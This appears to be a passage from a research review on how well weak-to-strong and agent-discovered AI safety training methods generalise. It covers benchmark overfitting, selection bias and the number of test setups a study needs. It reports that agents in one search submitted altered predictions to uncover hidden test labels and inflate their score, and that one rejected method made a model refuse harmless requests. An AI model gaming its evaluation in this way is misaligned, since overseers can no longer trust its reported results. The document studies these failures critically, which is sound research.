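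Varied benchmarks could help in two ways. They could improve selection, because a method that exploits a quirk of one benchmark gets a low overall score and the agents discard it. They could also improve design, because the agents knew which benchmarks counted, so those with three targets had a reason to look for a common cause from the start. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. If the benefit comes from selection, researchers could get much of it by running an ordinary search and then re-scoring its methods on further benchmarks.

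### Costs and shortcuts outside the score

A method found by searching on several benchmarks can still damage abilities that those benchmarks don't measure. The researchers checked general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and rejected methods that clearly lowered any of the three. But each check used only 200 to 300 test questions, so it could miss losses of up to 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but the fact that all ten methods dropped suggests a real decline.

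More benchmarks also don't help if the same shortcut works on all of them. In a further experiment, Yueh-Han and colleagues had agents work for a week on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. They used Petri for the score. With ten behaviours, a method could easily leave one unchanged and get a geometric mean of zero, so they replaced the formula with

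score = (*k* / 10) · (*c*₁ · *c*₂ · … · *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*)

where *k* is the number of behaviours that improved and the *c*s are the fractions closed on those. A method that closes 80% on one behaviour and nothing on the rest scores 8%. A method that closes 20% on all ten scores 20%.

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted method scored 21.6%. Another method scored 48.0% and did better on nine of the ten behaviours, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods rejected on this model, 69 failed that check. The researchers found the problem with a separate test that penalises refusals. Adding an eleventh harmful behaviour would not have exposed it, because refusing more improves the score for most such behaviours.

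Even then, the methods that won the agents' search made both models refuse slightly more often than before, and the increase was almost the largest the check allowed. A search can fit its methods to such a check just as it can to a test set.

The researchers used a similar joint score when they asked Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the safety gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The weak-to-strong method, by contrast, had a null result on Claude Sonnet 4. However, the 65% comes from the audit the agent was trying to improve, so it shows that the search worked on a production-scale model, but not that its result transfers to other tests.

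### Median-ranked methods and winners

If testing on several benchmarks makes a score more trustworthy, the methods with the highest scores should also do best on an independent test. Yueh-Han and colleagues checked this for deception and prompt injection. They ranked all methods that had passed the capability checks and scored above zero, then ran 100 Petri conversations for each of four methods from different points in the ranking. Petri rates the worst behaviour in a conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer.

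| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The median-ranked methods did about as well as the winners. On prompt injection, the median method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the winner did slightly worse than the median method, but the difference was well within the margin of error. Part of a winner's lead on the scored benchmarks may be luck, because the winner is the method with the best of many noisy scores.

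The ranking was somewhat informative, since methods near the bottom did much worse than those in the middle. On deception, the lowest-ranked method made the model less honest than before training, although it had slightly improved results on every scored benchmark. A median rank is also better than it sounds, because the ranking leaves out every method that failed on at least one benchmark.

The paper presents this finding as an open question, because four methods on each of two failures are too few to settle it. The audit scores are also imprecise. On deception, each score is uncertain by about 0.6 points, so the winner could be as much as 0.65 points safer than the median method, or about a third of the median method's own gain.

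They offer three explanations:

- **The benchmarks have a limit.** Once a method does reasonably well on them, further gains may reflect details that don't matter in open-ended conversations.
- **The models have a limit.** A small model with 30 minutes of training may not be able to become much safer without losing other abilities.
- **The gains continue but slow down.** The audit score might improve by the same amount each time the closed fraction doubles. Going from 1% to 60% is almost six doublings, while going from 60% to 82% is less than half of one, so the winner would be only slightly ahead even though nothing had levelled off.

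If the benchmarks are the limiting factor, adding new ones would help more than searching longer on the old ones, but if the models are, neither would help much.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests the benchmarks are at least part of the problem. The researchers repeated two searches but allowed only methods an AI judge considered surprising. On sycophancy, this raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but the new winner did worse in the Petri audit than the old one and was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the old and new winners both closed 41% of the headroom, but the new one was far safer in the audit.

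## How much one successful setup shows

A method's gain in one setup may come partly from an effect that carries over to most datasets and models, partly from the particular dataset or pair of models, and partly from luck. A single experiment measures only the total gain, so researchers have to compare several setups to tell these sources apart.

### The cases side by side

The table below lists the clearest re-tests of weak-to-strong methods, including a recent one that involves no training. *CritICL* (2026) uses a bank of smaller models' mistakes to guide a large model while it answers. The small and large models usually come from the same family, but the re-test used mistakes by Llama models to guide Qwen2.5-72B and mistakes by Qwen models to guide Llama-3.1-70B.

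| Method | Re-test | Datasets | Model pairs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence loss | Burns and colleagues | 22 language datasets, about half of them held out | GPT-4 as a held-out student | Held: median PGR rose from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Confidence loss | EleutherAI | 21 language datasets | 1 | Unclear: better on 16 datasets, but no significant average gain |
| Confidence loss | Xu and colleagues | HH-RLHF, CAI-Harmless | 6 | Mixed: better for all 6 pairs on HH-RLHF, worse for 5 of 6 on CAI-Harmless |
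| Confidence loss | Jeon and colleagues | Amazon reviews | 3 | Reversed: slightly worse in 5 of 5 comparisons |
| Bootstrapping | Burns and colleagues | Language tasks, reward modelling | GPT-4 series | Shrank: small gains on language, none on reward modelling |
| Co-supervised learning | Jeon and colleagues | Amazon reviews | 3 | Mixed: clear gain in 1 of 5 comparisons |
| Reverse KL | *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* | SciQ, BoolQ, CosmosQA | 2 | Held: better in 6 of 6 comparisons |
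| Reverse cross-entropy | Xu and colleagues | ImageNet | 2 | Reversed: 12 and 17 points worse |
| Agents' top method | Wen and colleagues | Mathematics, code | 1, the same as in the search | Held on mathematics, halved on code |
| EM posterior | Wen and colleagues | Helpfulness preferences | Claude Sonnet 4 as student | Vanished: gain within the noise |
| Bank of mistakes | *CritICL* | GSM8K, MATH, AMC23 | 2, across families | Shrank: still better than ordinary examples in the prompt, but by less than within a family |

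The confidence loss is the most thoroughly tested method, and its effect on performance ranges from a very large improvement to a small decline. Reverse KL has the most consistent results, though reverse losses did less well on Pythia models.

### What decides the sign

Several of these methods let the strong model's predictions override some of the weak labels. On a yes/no task, if a method overrides a share *s* of the labels and the strong model is right on a fraction *r* of those examples, label accuracy changes by *s*(2*r* − 1). Overriding 10% of the labels raises accuracy by 4 percentage points if the strong model is right 70% of the time, leaves it unchanged at 50%, and lowers it by 2 points at 40%. The same method can therefore help or harm, depending on which model is right more often when they disagree.

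A wide size gap usually makes the strong model right more often, which fits OpenAI's finding that the confidence loss helped the largest students and slightly harmed small ones. The strong model's existing knowledge also matters. One of the agents' methods failed on code because the student's answers before training were poor.

Better labels can make a method more or less helpful. Accurate labels leave fewer mistakes to correct, which may be why discarding unconfident labels helped OpenAI's students only when the labels were poor. But the student also learns the task from those labels. On BoolQ, the confidence loss hurt students supervised by GPT-2 but helped those supervised by a better Qwen model.

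These factors don't explain every result. With the same six model pairs, the confidence loss improved results on one set of chatbot preferences and worsened them on another, and nobody has a good explanation for the difference.

It's also unclear why reverse KL transferred better than most. This may be because it has no threshold or schedule to set, so less can go wrong in a new setup. Yao and colleagues warn that it could amplify extreme noise, because it pushes the student towards the supervisor's confident answers even when those are wrong. They tested it only on fairly small models and two preference datasets, and leave open whether the gain extends to larger models and more varied data.

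### Splitting a gain into its parts

A simple statistical model separates the sources of a gain:

observed gain = average effect + dataset effect + model-pair effect + seed noise

The average effect is what the method would gain on average across all the setups of interest. The dataset effect is how much better or worse than that average the method does on this dataset, and the model-pair effect is the same difference for this pair of models. Seed noise is the variation in results when researchers repeat the run with a new random seed.

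Running more seeds reduces only the variation between seeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the standard deviation of the gain is 0.08 PGR between datasets, 0.06 between model pairs and 0.05 between seeds. If these sources are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation between setups is √(0.08² + 0.06²) = 0.10. A single run in one setup typically differs from the average effect by about 0.112. Averaging five seeds reduces this to about 0.102, and averaging a thousand reduces it only to about 0.10.

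A single success is therefore weak evidence of a method's average effect. If a method gains 0.10 in one setup, even with seed noise completely averaged out, the 95% confidence interval for its average effect runs from about −0.10 to 0.30. Error bars over seeds would be tiny and wouldn't show this uncertainty. Researchers with one setup can't calculate the wider interval because they can't estimate how much the gain varies between setups.

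A positive average gain doesn't guarantee a gain in the next setup either. In another invented example, a method has an average gain of 0.02 PGR, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between setups. If the gains follow a bell curve, zero is 0.2 standard deviations below the average, and the method has about a 58% chance of improving a new setup. With the same standard deviation, the chance is 69% for an average gain of 0.05 and 84% for 0.10.

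Real results can resemble the 58% example. On CAI-Harmless, Xu and colleagues found that the confidence loss changed accuracy by −0.24, +0.63 and −0.07 points for three pairs of GPT-2 models. The average is 0.11 points and the standard deviation is 0.46, which would give a new pair about a 59% chance of improving. Three pairs are too few to estimate the spread well, and some of the spread is noise, but their average would clearly predict the next pair's result poorly.

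### How many setups a re-test needs

The number of datasets needed to detect a gain depends on how large the gain is relative to its spread:

n ≈ 6.2 · (spread / gain)²

A study needs about 6.2 × (spread / true gain)² setups to have an 80% chance of finding a real gain with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The spread is the standard deviation of the measured gains across setups, including seed noise. To pass the test, the average gain must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. For 80% of studies to pass, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, and (1.645 + 0.84)² is about 6.2.

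With a spread of 0.10, the formula gives:

| True average gain (PGR) | Datasets needed | Chance of detecting it with 21 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7 | Over 99% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 74% |
| 0.02 | 155 | 23% |

The figures are slightly optimistic for small studies, which also have to estimate the spread from their own data.

A study of 21 datasets would miss a real gain of 0.05 about 26% of the time. If the method had no effect, the study would find no gain 95% of the time. A null result is therefore 3.7 times as likely with no effect as with a gain of 0.05, so it is only weak evidence against a gain of that size. For a gain of 0.02 the ratio is 1.2, so a null result is almost no evidence against a gain that small. The same reasoning applies to EleutherAI's result for the confidence loss.

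Running more seeds can somewhat reduce the number of datasets a study needs. If single runs add seed noise of 0.05 to a spread of 0.10 across datasets, detecting a gain of 0.05 takes 31 datasets, compared with 25 without seed noise. Averaging many seeds would therefore save at most six datasets, and even five seeds on 25 datasets take about four times as many runs as one seed on 31. Extra seeds are worth adding when datasets are scarce or when results vary a lot from run to run, as they do on some small datasets.

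The formula also assumes that the datasets are independent. Twenty-five reading-comprehension datasets would provide less information than 25 datasets on unrelated subjects.

### Varying datasets and model pairs together

A study that adds datasets but keeps one pair of models never averages out the effect of that pair. In the earlier invented example, where pairs differ by 0.06, even a thousand datasets would leave an error of 0.06 in the estimated average effect. The next table uses the same numbers to compare ways of allocating 20 tests of a method against naive finetuning.

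| Design | Error in the estimated average effect (PGR) |
|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 1 model pair, 20 seeds | 0.101 |
| 1 dataset, 20 model pairs | 0.082 |
| 20 datasets, 1 model pair | 0.064 |
| 5 datasets, each with the same 4 model pairs | 0.048 |
| 20 datasets, each with a different model pair | 0.025 |

Testing each of four model pairs on each of five datasets estimates a method's average performance better than adding only datasets or only pairs, because both sources of variation partly average out. Giving every dataset its own pair estimates the average even better, but if the method fails on one dataset, researchers can't tell whether the dataset or the pair is responsible. When every pair is tested on every dataset, they can check how the same pair did on other datasets and how other pairs did on the same dataset.

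Crossing datasets with model pairs also reveals effects that the simple model leaves out. Co-supervised learning gained 1.35 points with a Llama pair on Amazon reviews by new reviewers, but gained nothing with a Qwen pair on those reviews or with either pair on reviews by familiar reviewers. Researchers who added only pairs would have attributed the lack of gain to the Qwen models, or to the familiar reviewers if they had added only datasets. All four combinations together show that the gain needed both the Llama pair and the new reviewers. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it adds another term to the model. When a method has large interactions, its result on a particular combination is hard to predict even from its average on each dataset and with each pair.

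### The best of 150 methods

The calculations so far assume that researchers chose the method before measuring its gain. If they try many methods and report the best, its score includes more luck than a typical score. Among 150 equally good methods with independent, bell-shaped noise, the best will look about 2.6 noise standard deviations better than it is, or 0.13 PGR if the standard deviation is 0.05.

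Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their search for ways to fix deception, jailbreaks and other failures. They compared the best of roughly 150 agent-made methods with the best human idea for each failure, choosing from about four human ideas per failure (30 for seven failures). If all the ideas were equally good, luck would make the best of four look about 1.0 standard deviations better than it is, compared with about 2.6 for the best of 150. Luck would therefore give the agents an advantage of about 1.6 standard deviations, and probably more, because the researchers ran each human idea with three seeds, which reduces the effect of luck on its score.

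The bias from picking the top-scoring method is smaller if the methods resemble each other. For sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Similar methods tend to get the same test questions right by luck, so 150 of them offer fewer independent chances of a lucky score than 150 unrelated methods would. The bias also shrinks if some methods are much better than the rest, since the winner is then more likely to be one of the better methods.

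Luck in picking the best of many methods can't explain most of the improvement in Wen and colleagues' weak-to-strong search, where the best PGR rose from 0.23 to 0.97. For the best of 150 equally good methods to gain 0.74 by chance, the noise in PGR would need a standard deviation of about 0.28. Even with 10,000 attempts, it would need to be about 0.19. Noise that large is implausible because the gap between supervisor and ceiling was wide.

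However, agents can learn about the test set in ways that this calculation ignores. Some agents in that search changed a single prediction, submitted both versions and checked which had the higher PGR. This revealed the true label, and they repeated it for the five test examples they were least sure about. The resulting gain would disappear on new test questions, even though it isn't luck.

Researchers can correct for lucky selection with little extra work by freezing the winning method, training it again with new seeds and scoring it once on fresh questions from the same dataset. If the score drops, luck or leaked information probably accounts for the difference.

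### Gains that are real but local

A method can pass that check and still fail on every other setup, because a search also tends to select methods that happen to suit the setup it uses. As another invented example, suppose 150 methods each have an average effect of zero, but each method's effect varies between setups with a spread of 0.10 PGR, and measurement noise is 0.05.

The best method in one setup will have a measured gain of about 0.29. If the researchers repeat the experiment in the same setup with new seeds and questions, the gain will fall to about 0.23, since a fifth of it was luck. They would reasonably conclude that the result had replicated, but the expected gain in a different setup is zero.

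The 0.23 is a real improvement on that dataset with those models, but it might come from a quirk in how the dataset's examples were collected, or from a type of mistake that this supervisor makes and others don't. Repeat runs can't reveal this, because they all use the same dataset and supervisor. An outside group that downloads the code and reproduces the published score usefully confirms that the original researchers measured correctly, but it doesn't test whether the method works with other datasets or models.

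The single-benchmark searches for prompt-injection and jailbreak defences seem to have found gains of this kind. The winning defences achieved much of the possible improvement on the benchmark they were scored on, but little or none on most others.

### Two precedents from machine learning

Before weak-to-strong training existed, machine-learning researchers had at least twice seen reported gains disappear in re-tests. The gains depended on a detail of the training recipe in one case, and on weak baselines and a favourable choice of dataset in the other.

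In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) re-tested methods for weakly supervised learning, which trains models on cheap, error-prone labels. The basic problem is the same as in weak-to-strong training, though the labels usually come from simple rules, such as keyword matches, rather than from a model. The published methods also used correct labels, often thousands, to choose settings and decide when to stop training. The researchers ran these methods on eight language datasets with five seeds each.

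Every method beat the weak labels it had learned from when it was given correct validation labels. With weak validation labels, the methods barely beat them and did no better than with randomly chosen settings. The correct labels were more useful for training than for validation. On most of the datasets, a model finetuned on ten correctly labeled examples per class did better than one of the best weak-supervision methods, which used the same examples only for validation.

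The researchers then added training on the correct labels after each method's training on the weak ones. The simplest baseline, ordinary finetuning on weak labels and then on correct ones, matched or beat the more elaborate methods. Much of the reported progress had come from information the methods were supposed to work without. A weak-to-strong study that uses true labels to tune its method risks the same mistake.

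The other case concerns domain generalisation, which aims to train a model on data from several sources so that it works on a new one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets. One was the plain baseline, which pools all the training data and minimises the average error. They gave every algorithm the same network, the same data augmentation and 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

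No algorithm beat the baseline's average accuracy by more than one point. The baseline also outperformed the best published results on the four datasets where the researchers compared the two, probably because they used a larger network and tuned it carefully. Many earlier gains were apparently measured against a weak baseline. The researchers note that some of the other methods might also improve with similar care, so the study does not prove them useless.

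A large gain on one dataset can make a problem look nearly solved, even when the method does worse than the baseline on another. Invariant risk minimisation came from the same 2019 paper as Colored MNIST, a set of coloured handwritten digits. When researchers used labels from the test domain to choose settings, it reached 70.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 58.5% for the baseline. On DomainNet, a much larger set of photographs and drawings, it trailed the baseline by 5.6 points. Without test-domain labels, its lead on Colored MNIST disappeared (51.8% against 52.0%).

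### Why one extra test set may not be enough

A common safeguard is to test on a second dataset from a different source. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one such test predicts success on another. They finetuned OPT and OLMo 2 models on one dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At several points during training, they measured the models' accuracy on that dataset and seven others.

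Models that are better at the task tend to score higher on every test set, so a plain correlation between two test sets would be high for that reason alone. The researchers therefore predicted each model's outside scores from its accuracy on the original dataset and subtracted the predictions from the actual scores. They then checked whether these differences were correlated across two outside test sets.

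The correlations followed no general pattern. Accuracy on the same two test sets could correlate positively for one model and negatively for another, and larger models were no more consistent. Final accuracies varied in a similar way. After both models were trained on the same dataset, OPT with 30 billion parameters scored 76.8% on science questions and 49.7%, no better than guessing, on tricky paraphrases, while OLMo 2 with 32 billion parameters scored 60.7% on the science questions and 69.6% on the paraphrases. A researcher who used only one of these tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model generalises better.

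The correlations compare stages of a training run rather than training methods, and cover only one task, so they don't directly measure how well weak-to-strong gains transfer. But they weaken the assumption that a method that passes one unfamiliar test will probably pass the next.

### When a narrow result deserves more trust

A gain that holds in only one setup can still be useful if that setup closely resembles the intended use. A company that always trains the same model on the same kind of data does not need a method that also works on chess. *The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) provides some support for this from ordinary training. It compares training methods on problems that are increasingly different from the training examples. Reinforcement learning did better than supervised finetuning on the problems most like the training examples, but all the methods did about equally well on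 the least similar ones.

This defence is harder to apply to weak-to-strong training, whose main purpose is to supervise models on tasks where people can't check the answers. Nobody can measure a gain on those tasks directly, so developers have to rely on results from tasks that differ at least in having checkable answers. Similar data isn't enough either if the model is trained further afterwards. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues did not test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally undergo.

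Results on small models, whether failures or successes, may not apply to large ones. Defenders of a method can fairly raise this about several of the null results, as EleutherAI does about its own experiments, but it applies equally to successes such as those from the agents' search. This uncertainty is a reason to test the method on larger models, but not to expect it to work there.

Evidence on how often results carry over to larger models is also one-sided. Researchers usually scale up methods that worked, so they learn how often successes persist but rarely how often methods that failed on small models work on larger ones. Re-running a few randomly chosen failed methods on a much larger student would show how seriously to take null results from small models.

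The best reason to trust a narrow result is knowing why the method works. Researchers can then check whether the same conditions hold in a new setup before using the method there. Bootstrapping and EM posterior both have a simple check of this kind, which takes far less work than a full re-test.

Some indirect evidence suggests that effects people can predict transfer more often. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes a search for training datasets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The search used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the researchers then trained five other models on the same data. The datasets also worked on all five models in 84% of cases where AI auditors had correctly identified the effect in a multiple-choice test, compared with 53% where no auditor had. Even the surprising effects often transferred, but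 the test for transfer was lenient, because any statistically significant increase in the behaviour counted.

An explanation devised after seeing a result deserves less confidence, since researchers can usually find a plausible story for any gain. The explanation RAVEN gives for its success, for example, doesn't fit its results on text. A mechanism justifies wider trust once researchers have used it to predict correctly where the method will fail as well as where it will work. For the confidence loss, they could use a small set of trusted labels to measure how often the student is right when it disagrees with its supervisor. Before training anything, they could then use this measurement to predict whether the loss will help or hurt on each of 20 new datasets.
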